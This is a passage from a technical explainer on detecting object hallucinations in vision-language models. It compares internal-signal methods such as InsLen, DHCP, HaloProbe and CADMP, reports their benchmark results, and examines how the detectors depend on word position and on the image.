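GLSim combines a local and a global comparison. For the local one, it uses the logit lens to select the K visual tokens that give the object word the highest probability. It then averages their similarity to the word's own hidden state hₒ:

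local similarity = (1 ÷ K) × Σ cos(hₒ, vₖ).

The global comparison uses vectors that summarize the whole image and the prompt. For LLaVA-1.5, K is 32. The final score for that model weights the global part at 0.6 and the local part at 0.4.

Patches can resemble hallucinated objects, not only real ones. Lai and colleagues give the example of spoons and knives, which look alike in a small patch because both are silver. In the kitchen photograph, the patches most similar to "banana" would probably show apples, and their similarity could still be fairly high.

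### The Instruction Lens Score

Lai and colleagues found a way to correct for such patches. The tokens of the user's instruction, such as "Please describe the image in detail", come after the visual tokens, so their hidden states can draw on the whole picture. When the researchers applied the logit lens to these tokens, it returned words for things in the image. In one picture of skiers, the instruction tokens gave high probabilities to "people", "snow" and "ski", but a low probability to "bag", a hallucinated object that the visual tokens had supported.

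The Instruction Lens Score, or InsLen, builds on this. For an object word o and an instruction token with hidden state z, the confidence is the probability that softmax(W z ÷ 10) gives to o. The score has two parts:

A = highest confidence × local similarity

B = c × (2 − ‖hₒ − z̄‖ ÷ ‖hₒ‖)

InsLen = 0.4 × A + 0.6 × B

Here c is the average of the four highest confidences among the instruction tokens, and z̄ is the average of those four tokens' hidden states. Double bars denote a vector's length. Part A reduces the local similarity when the instruction tokens do not support the object. Part B checks whether the word's hidden state is close to those of the instruction tokens that support it most.

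The table shows the calculation for "apples" and "banana" with invented numbers. Dividing by 10 before the softmax spreads the probability over the whole vocabulary, so the confidences are small, and the table lists them in ten-thousandths.

| Quantity | "apples" | "banana" |
|---|---|---|
| Local similarity | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Highest confidence | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Average of the top four, c | 1.5 | 0.4 |
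| Distance term, ‖hₒ − z̄‖ ÷ ‖hₒ‖ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| A | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| B | 1.65 | 0.36 |
| InsLen | 1.31 | 0.29 |

Local similarity barely distinguishes the two words, but the InsLen score of "apples" is more than four times that of "banana", so any threshold between the two scores would flag only "banana".

Lai and colleagues had models describe images from MSCOCO, which covers 80 kinds of object, and Objects365, which covers 365. They labelled the objects with CHAIR's matching procedure. The table shows AUROCs.

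| Method | LLaVA-1.5, MSCOCO | Qwen3-VL, MSCOCO | LLaVA-1.5, Objects365 | Qwen3-VL, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| SVAR | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| ContextualLens | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GLSim | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| InsLen | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Most of the improvement comes from the instruction tokens. On MSCOCO with LLaVA-1.5, their highest confidence alone reached an AUROC of 0.80, while local similarity alone reached 0.74. Multiplying SVAR by this confidence raised its AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81. A longer instruction with the same meaning helped with LLaVA-1.5 (0.89 instead of 0.87), possibly because it gives the model more positions to store information about the image.

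The method works less well for colors, materials and positions. On CLEVR, a set of questions about simple computer-generated scenes, InsLen had an AUROC of 0.78 for Qwen3-VL but only 0.62 for LLaVA-1.5, where GLSim was no better than guessing.

*Visual Hallucination Detection in Large Vision-Language Models via Evidential Conflict* (2025) describes a formula that treats the features in the model's last layers as separate pieces of evidence about the next token, rather than comparing words with patches. It uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical method for combining evidence, to measure how strongly these pieces conflict. More conflict means a higher risk of hallucination.

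### How to train a probe

All of these formulas rely on a guess about what a hallucination looks like inside the model, whereas a probe learns this from examples. *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), an early comparison of detectors that need no reference answer, found that supervised methods, which learn from labels, did best.

*EnsemHalDet* is an example of how to build a detector from hidden states. The researchers had three models answer questions from CRAG-MM, a set of 3,874 questions about images. GPT-4o mini compared each answer with a reference answer and labelled it correct or hallucinated. As each model wrote an answer, the researchers recorded every layer's hidden state at every token, then averaged these over the answer to get one vector e per layer, regardless of the answer's length.

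For each layer, they then fitted a logistic regression,

p = σ(w · e + b),

where the function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for hallucinated answers and low for correct ones. To score a new answer, the detector records the same vectors and applies the formula.

The researchers also trained a classifier on the output of every attention head. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers with 28 heads each, which makes 784 head classifiers and 28 layer classifiers. They kept those with the best AUROC on held-out answers, added them to the ensemble one at a time as long as the result improved, and stopped at ten. A final logistic regression combines their scores.

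The table shows AUROCs on CRAG-MM. "Compressed" means the researchers first reduced each hidden state from several thousand numbers to the size of one head's output, using principal component analysis. This technique keeps the directions in which the hidden states vary most.

| Detector | Llama-3.2-11B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer, full vectors | 0.755 | 0.775 | 0.721 |
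| Best single layer, compressed | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.818 |
| Several layers, compressed | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.817 |
| Several layers and attention heads | 0.849 | 0.874 | 0.818 |

In *EnsemHalDet*, compression made a much larger difference than combining detectors, which the paper presents as its main contribution. A classifier trained on about 3,100 answers, each represented by a vector of several thousand numbers, can easily fit accidental patterns. Combining did help the weaker classifiers for attention heads, raising their AUROC for Llama from 0.787 to 0.843.

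The labels also affect what the probe learns. GPT-4o mini was instructed to count an answer as wrong if it lacked essential details, so "hallucinated" here includes incomplete answers. By this standard, the models got about 80 percent of the questions wrong. The test set therefore contained only about 60 to 80 correct answers, too few to establish small differences between detectors.

### DHCP and the pattern of attention

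SVAR reduces attention to a single number, whereas *DHCP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses a classifier on the whole attention pattern to detect hallucinations. For every visual token, layer and attention head, it records the average attention from the answer's tokens to that visual token. In LLaVA-1.5 this makes 576 × 32 × 32 = 589,824 numbers.

The numbers go into a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units and two outputs, "hallucination" and "no hallucination". The connections to the hidden layer have about 75 million weights, compared with seven billion in LLaVA-1.5. For one of the models, training the detector took only about 30 seconds per pass through the data.

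The researchers generated yes/no questions in the style of POPE for 22,670 MSCOCO images. These were easy to label because the images' annotations provided the correct answers. They trained the detector on 326,448 questions and tested it on 81,612 questions about other images. Only 10 to 20 percent of the answers were wrong, so the detector could have done well by rarely flagging anything. To prevent this, they showed it wrong answers more often during training.

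| Model | Share of answers that were wrong | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.5% | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 13.0% | 82.5% | 85.9% |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 11.3% | 66.6% | 89.0% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 14.2% | 64.1% | 78.4% |

For InternVL, the detector flagged only 5.7 percent of the correct answers, but these false alarms made up a third of its flags. Zhang and colleagues report that most of them involved answers where the model was nearly undecided. They argue that such answers deserve a warning even when they are right.

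These are good results for errors that are hard to see, but the training and test questions have the same form and come from the same image collection. The classifier also needs a fixed number of inputs. Qwen2.5-VL produces more visual tokens for larger images, so users would have to resize their images or fill the missing positions.

### Adding up evidence from several tokens

DHCP averages over the answer, which can hide a change that occurs at a single word. An earlier kind of probe used only the logits of the first answer token. Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai (2025), in *Diverging Towards Hallucination*, argue that errors often become visible only later. Their method, MTRE, uses up to ten tokens. A classifier converts each token's logits, about 32,000 numbers, into a probability p that the answer is reliable. The detector then adds the log-odds:

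Λ = Σ log(p ÷ (1 − p)).

MTRE flags an answer if Λ is negative. Suppose a model counts the apples and begins "There are five", and the classifier gives these tokens 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1. Λ is then 0.85 + 0.41 − 2.20 = −0.94, so MTRE flags the answer, whereas a probe that stopped at the first token would have accepted it.

Adding log-odds is correct only if the tokens provide independent evidence. Zollicoffer and colleagues assume this to keep the calculation simple. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so the sum probably overstates how certain the verdict is.

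The extra tokens helped in some tasks. The AUROC, averaged over four older models with about seven billion parameters, rose from 0.87 to 0.92 for counting overlapping circles and from 0.85 to 0.91 for triangles. It rose only from 0.89 to 0.90 for counting the points where two lines cross, and both methods scored 0.71 on MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with images. At this setting, the method cannot detect errors after the tenth token, so it is unsuitable for finding mistakes near the end of a long caption.

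### HalluShift++ and FaithSCAN

Other probes combine different kinds of signal. *HALLUSHIFT++* (Nath, Basu et al., 2025) splits a description into pieces, each of which is an object ("apples"), an attribute ("green apples") or a relation ("mug left of bowl"). It describes the model's state with 74 numbers, including the similarity between an early and a late layer, how strongly attention concentrates on a few positions, and the share of tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.5. Three more numbers give the piece's length, its position in the description and the total number of pieces. A neural network then labels each piece as correct or as one of three kinds of error.

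On descriptions from eight models, the AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.97. HalluShift, the researchers' earlier method for text models, reached 0.52 to 0.71 on the same data. But the improvement may have little to do with internal signals. In an analysis of one model, the most important input was the position of the piece in the description (importance 0.21), followed by the number of pieces (0.03), and anyone can compute both from the finished text. Chen and colleagues found that many white-box detectors rely on word position to varying degrees.

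*FaithSCAN* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines signals from the answer tokens (probabilities, entropies and hidden states) with the vision encoder's patch vectors, taken both before and after the projection layer. A separate small network compresses each of these three signals to 64 numbers. The detector then combines the results into one probability, giving more weight to those that seem most informative for the answer at hand. A larger vision-language model produced the training labels by comparing each answer with the image and a reference answer. People checked 100 cases per dataset and agreed with the model's labels in 95 to 99 percent of them.

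The answer tokens were the most useful source. Patch vectors alone were weak, but adding them helped considerably on POPE, where errors often begin when the model fails to recognize an object. They helped little or inconsistently on questions that require more reasoning. Hidden states from the middle layers worked better than those from the first or last layers.

Tong and colleagues tested three models on three datasets, and FaithSCAN had the best AUROC in only three of the nine combinations. In two others, a plain logistic regression did slightly better. For Qwen3-VL on VQA v2, a collection of everyday questions about photographs, FaithSCAN scored 0.70. Asking Qwen3-VL whether its answer was true and using the probability it assigned to "true" scored 0.78.

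### UniProbe

While FaithSCAN and DHCP return one verdict per answer, *UniProbe* (Samuel, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) scores every token and keeps the connections between tokens that other probes average away. It represents the answer as a graph whose nodes are the answer's tokens, plus the image patches and question tokens that received the most attention. Each node carries its hidden state, and links run to each answer token from the positions it attended to most strongly.

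The graph might link "banana" to two patches in the bowl, the word "apples" and a word from the question. The detector repeats three steps on the graph. A graph neural network passes information along the links, a vision transformer relates the patches to their neighbours in the image, and a recurrent network processes the answer tokens in order. A final layer then turns the result for each answer token into a probability. If "banana" depends mainly on "apples" and on patches that show something else, the detector can learn to treat this combination as a warning sign.

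The F1 on object errors in POPE was 63.1 percent, compared with 41.0 percent for the best earlier method. These figures cannot be compared with DHCP's because the tests differ.

A second version works during generation. It reads the answer only in the forward direction, so it can score each token as soon as the model produces it. If the probability of a hallucination exceeds the threshold, the software rejects the token, bars its first piece from that position and has the model generate a replacement, which might be "a postcard" instead of "a banana". This reduced object hallucinations by up to 55 percent, and generation took only 6 percent longer.

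Because public training data contain other models' errors, Samuel and colleagues also adapt the detector to the model it will monitor. They have that model caption a small set of Objects365 images, use CHAIR to label the objects in the captions, and train the detector further on the labeled captions.

### Access and delay

Most of these methods do not require the model to generate anything new, but copying large numbers of vectors out of the model still takes time, often much more than the detector's own calculation.

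| Method | Signals it needs | Labelled examples | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR | Attention weights | No | 13 to 16 ms per answer |
| GLSim | Hidden states, output matrix | No | 95 to 537 ms per answer |
| InsLen | Hidden states, output matrix | No | 105 to 565 ms per answer |
| EnsemHalDet | Hidden states, attention-head outputs, or both | Yes | 0.6 to 2.7 s for an answer that takes 2.5 s |
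| DHCP | Attention to every visual token | Yes | One pass through a small network |
| MTRE | All logits for up to ten tokens | Yes | One small calculation per token |
| HalluShift++ | Hidden states, attention, token probabilities | Yes | Splitting the text, one pass through a small network |
| FaithSCAN | Token probabilities, hidden states, image vectors | Yes | 6 to 12 ms, plus extraction |
| UniProbe | Hidden states, attention | Yes | 6 percent of generation time |

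The lower times for SVAR, GLSim and InsLen are for LLaVA-1.5, which took 1.9 seconds to generate an answer, and the higher times are for Qwen3-VL, which took 19.6 seconds. InsLen therefore added 6 percent to the generation time for LLaVA-1.5 and 3 percent for Qwen3-VL. With FaithSCAN, generating an answer and extracting the signals took 2 to 4 seconds longer than with a detector that used only token probabilities.

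If the model is available only through a commercial interface, a user can pass its finished answer to an open model and read that model's signals instead. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* did this with answers supplied by the span-marking contest, training probes on the hidden states of Qwen3-VL. The probes performed much better when they could also use the states at the image tokens. Such a detector measures how the second model processes the answer, so it may miss errors that both models would make.

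### HALP: estimating the risk before the answer

HALP, which Kogilathota and colleagues presented at the EACL conference in March 2026, applies a probe to vectors that the model computes before it writes its first token. The researchers compared three kinds:

- **Visual features** are the average of the vision encoder's patch vectors. They contain nothing about the question.
- **Vision-token states** are hidden states of the decoder at the last visual token.
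- **Query-token states** are hidden states of the decoder at the end of the question, where the model can combine the question with the whole image.

Eight models answered 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. Two-thirds of the questions were yes/no, and GPT-4 labelled the answers. The researchers trained a separate probe for each model and each kind of vector on 80 percent of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table shows AUROCs, and the decoder states come from the last layer.

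| Model | Visual features | Vision-token state | Query-token state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4-VL-5.6B | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

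The query-token state worked best for every model except FastVLM. That makes sense because the same photograph can be easy or hard depending on the question. A model may count the apples correctly and still fail to identify the pyramid. In Gemma, the signal rose from 0.72 in the first decoder layer to 0.92 halfway through and 0.93 at the end. In Molmo, it was strongest halfway through, at 0.94.

Kogilathota and colleagues also broke the query-token results down by subject. Averaged over the models, the probe's AUROC was 0.86 for recognizing attributes and 0.69 for questions about knowledge and identity. It was only 0.46, no better than guessing, for questions about time and video, where the models hallucinated in 47 percent of cases and a warning would have been most useful.

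None of the eight subjects reached the overall average of 0.87. This suggests that the probe succeeds partly by recognizing kinds of questions that models often get wrong. Ranking a video question above a question about color improves the overall AUROC, but it does not help a user decide which of two video questions the model will answer correctly.

Even a perfect version of HALP could not judge a particular answer if the model chooses its words at random. Using the earlier notation, in which e(x, y) is 1 if output y is wrong for input x, the most it can estimate is

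r(x) = Σ p(y | x) × e(x, y),

the share of the model's possible answers that are wrong, weighted by their probability. In the earlier postcard example, where four of ten sampled answers were wrong, the ideal score would be about 0.4 whichever answer the user received. If the model always picks the likeliest word, the input does determine the answer, and the probe could in principle predict whether the answer as a whole will be right.

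HALP can help decide whether the model should answer at all. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest declining the riskiest questions, asking the user to clarify them, or sending them to a stronger model. The probe takes 10 to 15 milliseconds, less than 1 percent of the time needed to generate a typical 100-token answer.

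## Whether internal signals depend on the image and transfer between models

A score based on internal signals can pick out false objects in a caption without measuring anything about the image. Models often name the obvious things in a picture first and the doubtful ones later, so false objects are more common near the end of a caption. In the kitchen photograph, a model might name the apples, the bowl and the mug before adding a spoon that is not there. A score that rose with each word would rank the spoon as the most suspect object, even though the score did not depend on the image.

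### Word position as a detector

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues at Princeton examined how far existing detectors depend on this pattern. They chose seven training-free methods that score each word as the model generates it. Two use only the model's output probabilities (the word's negative log-probability and the entropy of the next-token distribution). The other five are Internal Confidence, ContextualLens, GLSim, SVAR and the Prelim Attention Score. Six open models described 5,000 MSCOCO images, and the researchers used CHAIR to label the objects. They excluded the word "orange" because CHAIR repeatedly counted the color as the fruit.

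They compared these methods with a baseline, the position of the object's first token in the caption. A second version divides this position by the caption's length, so it can be computed only once the caption is finished. The table shows AUROCs.

| Score | LLaVA-1.5-13B, MSCOCO | Qwen3-VL, MSCOCO | Six models, MSCOCO | Six models, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.832 | 0.739 | 0.797 | 0.660 |
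| Position ÷ length | 0.846 | 0.742 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| Prelim Attention Score | 0.834 | 0.771 | 0.812 | 0.686 |
| SVAR | 0.814 | 0.793 | 0.813 | 0.701 |
| GLSim | 0.828 | 0.647 | 0.795 | 0.714 |
| ContextualLens | 0.823 | 0.674 | 0.732 | 0.618 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.748 | 0.691 | 0.762 | 0.669 |
| Entropy | 0.736 | 0.685 | 0.719 | 0.644 |
| Negative log-probability | 0.722 | 0.665 | 0.703 | 0.639 |

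For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position divided by length beat all seven detectors. For Qwen3-VL, only the two attention scores did better than position. The results were similar with a second ordinary prompt, with randomly sampled captions, and after Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed words that did not refer to objects, such as "phone" in "phone number".

Position fell more than any other score on Objects365. For Qwen3-VL it dropped to 0.57, because false objects no longer appeared late as reliably, while SVAR still reached 0.72. SVAR must therefore carry some information beyond position, at least in that model. But the researchers chose the layers and other settings separately for each collection. For Qwen3-VL, SVAR used layers 2 to 21 on MSCOCO and 10 to 35 on Objects365, so the last column doesn't measure how well a detector tuned on one collection would work on the other.

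A detector could match the baseline without using position if both picked out the same difficult objects. To test whether detectors use position, Chen and colleagues changed the text before objects that appeared in the fifth sentence or later. In one version they deleted the earlier sentences, which moved the object towards the start. In the other they replaced those sentences with filler such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced", which removed the content but kept the object in roughly the same position. A score that falls after deletion but not after replacement depends on position.

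By this measure, in LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 98 percent of the fall in the Prelim Attention Score, 93 percent of the fall in SVAR, 67 percent in GLSim and 20 percent in ContextualLens. Internal Confidence did not change, since it uses only the visual tokens. The direct effect of position was smaller in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. The attention scores probably track position because each new word takes some attention away from the image.

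### Taking the image away

The researchers then kept each caption and its labels but gave the model a plain gray image. A detector that relies on the image should then perform no better than chance. Negative log-probability, entropy and Internal Confidence fell to chance, and ContextualLens and GLSim stayed slightly above it. SVAR and the Prelim Attention Score kept most of their performance with the LLaVA models and InstructBLIP.

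Results were more mixed in other models. SVAR got worse without the image in Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, as did the Prelim Attention Score in InternVL2. But in Qwen3.5, a newer model, SVAR depended on the image even less than in Qwen3-VL.

The gray image also helps sort hallucinations by their source. If the model still predicts the false object without the original image, the error probably comes from the text. If the prediction changes, the original image contributed to the error. For this comparison, the researchers used the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision over all thresholds. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the base rate.

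On text-based errors in LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five white-box methods beat both probability scores, by 0.12 to 0.24. On errors that involved the image, they had no consistent advantage, and some did worse by up to 0.11. So if a model mistakes a red ball for an apple because the two look alike, reading its attention may help no more than reading its token probabilities.

Finally, Chen and colleagues asked the models to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, as an assistant for blind users might. Hallucinations then appeared much earlier in the captions. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and the Prelim Attention Score fell almost to chance on objects that the model had also named under the ordinary prompt, and Internal Confidence, ContextualLens and GLSim did better than these attention scores. The drop was smaller for Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4.

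### Separating position from internal evidence

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) found in *HaloProbe* that position can reverse the apparent link between attention and hallucination. The invented figures below show how.

| | Early in the caption | Late in the caption | Average attention to the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 80 words, attention 0.30 | 20 words, attention 0.10 | 0.26 |
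| False objects | 20 words, attention 0.32 | 80 words, attention 0.12 | 0.16 |

In LLaVA-1.5's captions for 5,000 MSCOCO images, false objects received at least as much attention as real ones at most positions. They received slightly more both early and late in the caption, but their overall average was lower because most of them came late, when attention is lower. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

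Repetition has a similar effect. Captions repeat real objects more often than false ones, and a first mention gets more attention than a later one. When the researchers compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and false objects largely disappeared.

An object's position is useful for detecting hallucinations, but a classifier trained on it may learn little else. HaloProbe therefore uses two classifiers. The first, g, estimates the probability that an object is real from its position and the number of times it has occurred. The second, f, also receives internal signals, including the attention of every head in every layer. HaloProbe balances f's training data by repeating examples of the rarer class until there are equal numbers of real and false objects for each combination of position and occurrence count. Since these two factors then can't predict the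 label, f has to learn from the internal signals.

Because of this balance, Bayes' rule turns the output of f into a likelihood ratio:

f ÷ (1 − f) = P(internal signals | real, outside factors) ÷ P(internal signals | false, outside factors).

Multiplying this by the odds g ÷ (1 − g) gives the odds that the object is real. Written as a probability, this is

p = f g ÷ (f g + (1 − f)(1 − g)).

Suppose f is 0.3 for "banana", so the internal signals count against it. Then p is 0.89 if the word comes early, where g is 0.95, but only 0.39 if it comes late, where g is 0.6.

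On ordinary LLaVA-1.5 captions, HaloProbe had an AUROC of 0.935. Replacing the attention signals with random noise lowered it to 0.828, while doing the same to the outside factors lowered it only to 0.921. The pattern of attention across individual heads and layers thus carries information that an average such as SVAR loses.

Zohrabi and colleagues also tested HaloProbe on objects that break the usual pattern, with false objects at positions 10 to 30 and real objects at positions 110 to 130. Its average accuracy on the two groups was 62.3 percent. A conventionally trained baseline reached 52.7 percent, barely better than chance.

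Another test suggests that balanced training mainly changes where scores fall relative to the threshold. On test data balanced by position, f reached an accuracy of 77.6 percent with balanced training and 72.5 percent with ordinary training. But its AUROC was almost the same, at 0.877 and 0.876, so balanced training did not help it rank the objects. On the natural mix of positions, both versions had an AUROC of about 0.92. Internal signals thus remain useful after controlling for position, though less so than the usual test suggests.

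The final score still includes g, which reflects the order of objects in ordinary captions. If a prompt asked for small objects first, g would be wrong and would need re-estimating from labelled captions. Because the two parts are separate, f might not need retraining, provided that the internal signals behave the same way under the new prompt.

### Covering the part of the image that matters

CADMP, the detector described in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, checks directly whether a word depends on the image. It first measures how the distribution of attention over the visual tokens changes between neighbouring layers. For layer i, with attention pᵢ(x) on visual token x, the change is

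Kᵢ = Σ pᵢ(x) log(pᵢ(x) ÷ pᵢ₋₁(x)).

CADMP finds the largest change in attention and takes the attention map from the layer just before it. It covers the most-attended 30 percent of the image in gray and recomputes the probability of the same word. If covering the bowl lowers the probability of "apples" from 0.9 to 0.4, the word probably depends on that part of the image. If "banana" stays at 0.6, the model may be relying on the text. A small classifier combines the changes in attention with the two probabilities and their difference.

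As with SVAR, a yellowish patch on an apple could mislead this check, because covering the patch may lower the probability of "banana" too.

The table compares CADMP with DHCP, which classifies the whole attention pattern, and with plain entropy. Pascal VOC is another collection of annotated photographs. The figures are AUROCs, with training and test examples from the same collection.

| Model | Detector | MSCOCO captions | POPE | Pascal VOC |
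|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CADMP | 0.874 | 0.814 | 0.949 |
| | DHCP | 0.818 | 0.607 | 0.922 |
| | Entropy | 0.726 | 0.811 | 0.858 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CADMP | 0.826 | 0.825 | 0.921 |
| | DHCP | 0.720 | 0.747 | 0.912 |
| | Entropy | 0.654 | 0.808 | 0.909 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | CADMP | 0.871 | 0.811 | 0.928 |
| | DHCP | 0.788 | 0.722 | 0.788 |
| | Entropy | 0.624 | 0.832 | 0.899 |

CADMP outperforms entropy by a large margin on captions but little or not at all on POPE, where the answers are "yes" or "no" and word position hardly varies. Some of its lead on captions may therefore come from word position. In the Princeton tests, position alone scored 0.834 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, although on a different sample of MSCOCO captions.

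DHCP's results also vary widely. With LLaVA-1.5, it scored 0.922 on Pascal VOC but only 0.607 on POPE. Its developers reported much better results on similar yes/no questions, but they trained it on far more such questions than POPE contains, which may explain the difference.

CADMP can detect false attributes and relations as well as false objects. In tests with Qwen2.5-VL on AMBER's questions, it outperformed the methods it was compared with in all three categories.

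### Moving a probe to another model

Some methods fail on particular models regardless of which model wrote the caption. Chen and colleagues had one model write captions and another read them, then computed the scores from the reader's signals. GLSim always did worst when Qwen3-VL was the reader, and ContextualLens when Gemma 4 was. So the cause seems to be how these models represent images and words, rather than the captions they write.

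*HalluWord* (November 2026) addresses a more basic problem with trained probes. Hidden states in two models may differ in length, and their tokenizers may split the same word differently. Even when the lengths match, numbers in the same position have no common meaning across the models. For example, swapping the first two numbers in every hidden state of a model and adjusting its weights to match would leave its answers unchanged, but a probe trained on the old order would read the wrong numbers.

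To study transfer, the researchers collected 91,869 unedited answers that six models gave to the same questions about images. GPT-6.1-sol and Claude 5.0 Opus marked the hallucinated words, and people reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed. The test set has 1,500 questions, each answered by all six models, and half of the questions are about AI-generated images.

The researchers' first solution, OmniProbe, translates one model's hidden states into another's. They trained a probe on labelled answers from LLaVA-1.5 and then froze it. Next, they passed each new model's answers through LLaVA as well, which gave them two vectors for every word: u from the new model and z from LLaVA, compressed to 256 numbers. They fitted a matrix W that minimizes

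Σ ‖W(u − ū) − (z − z̄)‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where ū and z̄ are averages and the last term keeps the weights small. This step needs no hallucination labels. Afterwards, the detector reads only the new model's states, translates them with W and applies the old probe.

Transfer requires matching the vectors word by word. An earlier method, ComnHallu, aligns only the main directions in which the two models' states vary. It had an AUROC of 0.52 when transferring from LLaVA to GLM-4.6V, compared with 0.90 for OmniProbe.

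The second solution, OmniDetect, avoids the problem by not using the internal signals of the model that wrote the answer. It is a version of Qwen3.8-27B trained to estimate, from the image, question and answer, the probability that each word is hallucinated. In a second stage of training, it learned to imitate a copy of itself that was also given the reference answer. The training answers came from all of the six models except Qwen3.5.

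The table shows F1 scores in percent for hallucinated words. The first row of probes uses labels from each model, while OmniProbe uses only LLaVA's.

| Detector | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL2 | GLM-4.6V | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 35.4 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 16.6 | 22.9 | 22.8 |
| Separate probe for each model | 68.7 | 55.2 | 58.0 | 54.1 | 53.1 | – |
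| OmniProbe | 67.7 | 53.0 | 55.6 | 42.1 | 47.2 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained for the task | 68.0 | 58.3 | 58.6 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 52.4 |
| OmniDetect | 78.9 | 68.9 | 70.2 | 64.5 | 68.0 | 64.5 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 78.7 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 63.3 | 70.7 | 65.8 |

On Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2, OmniProbe scores within about 2 points of a separate probe, but on GLM-4.6V it scores 12 points lower. AUROC on GLM-4.6V is nearly the same for both, at 0.90 for OmniProbe and 0.91 for the separate probe. The reported F1 and sensitivity imply that only about 31 percent of the words OmniProbe flagged in GLM's answers were hallucinated, compared with 49 percent for the separate probe. Precision is this low partly because only 6.4 percent of GLM's words are hallucinated.

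OmniDetect beats the separate probes on every model, by 10 to 15 points. Its F1 is 64.5 on Qwen3.5 and averages 70.1 on the other five models. GPT-6.1-sol and the untrained Qwen3.8-27B, which had no training answers from any of the six models, also drop by about 5 points on Qwen3.5, so its errors are probably harder to find and OmniDetect's lower F1 need not be due to poor transfer. GPT-6.1-sol has an advantage in this comparison because it helped to create the labels.

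Transfer looks much better on HalLoc, whose answers contain inserted errors. The researchers tested all 30 pairings of a source model with a different target, and the mean F1 for each source was between 84 and 86 percent, compared with 49 to 54 percent on the models' own answers. But every model in the HalLoc test read the same supplied text, so someone who wants to monitor a new model should expect results closer to the lower range.

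### How to read a high score

A detector that depends on word position can still be useful. If people use it only on one model's ordinary captions of similar photographs, a high AUROC on such captions is good evidence that it will rank objects well. A high AUROC is much weaker evidence that the detector will work with another prompt, kind of image or model, and it does not show that the detector uses the image.

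Chen and colleagues recommend that researchers compare every new detector with a word-position baseline and measure how much the detector's performance falls without the image. Both checks take little work and require no new labels. The prompt that asks for small objects first is also useful, because it changes where errors occur in the text without changing the images.

Combining methods may also reduce the dependence on position. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on word position, then added the detectors' scores in groups. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position combined with SVAR and the Prelim Attention Score gave an AUPRC of 0.53. Adding ContextualLens and GLSim raised this to 0.61, Internal Confidence to 0.66, and the two probability scores to 0.71. Weak detectors can therefore catch errors that stronger ones miss. In Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5, however, Internal Confidence and the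 probability scores added little. The combined detector still uses position as an input, and its weights come from training on ordinary MSCOCO captions, so a change of prompt could cause errors.

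## Turning a score into a decision

A detector's score affects users only when a system compares it with a threshold and acts on the result. If a high score means an answer is suspect, lowering the threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more correct answers. The best threshold depends on what happens to flagged answers and how often the model is wrong.

### What can follow a flag

The simplest option is to withhold the whole answer, which suits short answers because they contain little besides the flagged claim. In a long description, the system can instead delete just the flagged claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that this often leaves an incomplete or unhelpful answer, and that false claims can return if a language model rewrites the remaining text. For example, if the system deleted the claim about the bowl from the kitchen caption,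 the caption would still describe a mug "to the left of it", but "it" would no longer refer to anything.

The system can also generate a new answer and check it. This works well if the first error was bad luck, but less well if the question is hard for the model. Suppose the model gets a question wrong 90 percent of the time, and the detector catches 80 percent of wrong answers and passes 90 percent of correct ones. Each attempt then has an 18 percent chance of being wrong and passing, and a 9 percent chance of being right and passing. Two-thirds of the answers that eventually pass would be wrong, however many attempts the system makes.

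Sending the answer to a person is safer but takes time. A faster option is to check the image again automatically. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks doubtful claims against five enlarged sections of the image before deciding whether to keep them.

These options differ in what mistakes cost. Let M be the cost of missing a hallucination, F the cost of flagging a correct answer, and p the probability that the answer is hallucinated. Flagging is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

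p > F ÷ (F + M).

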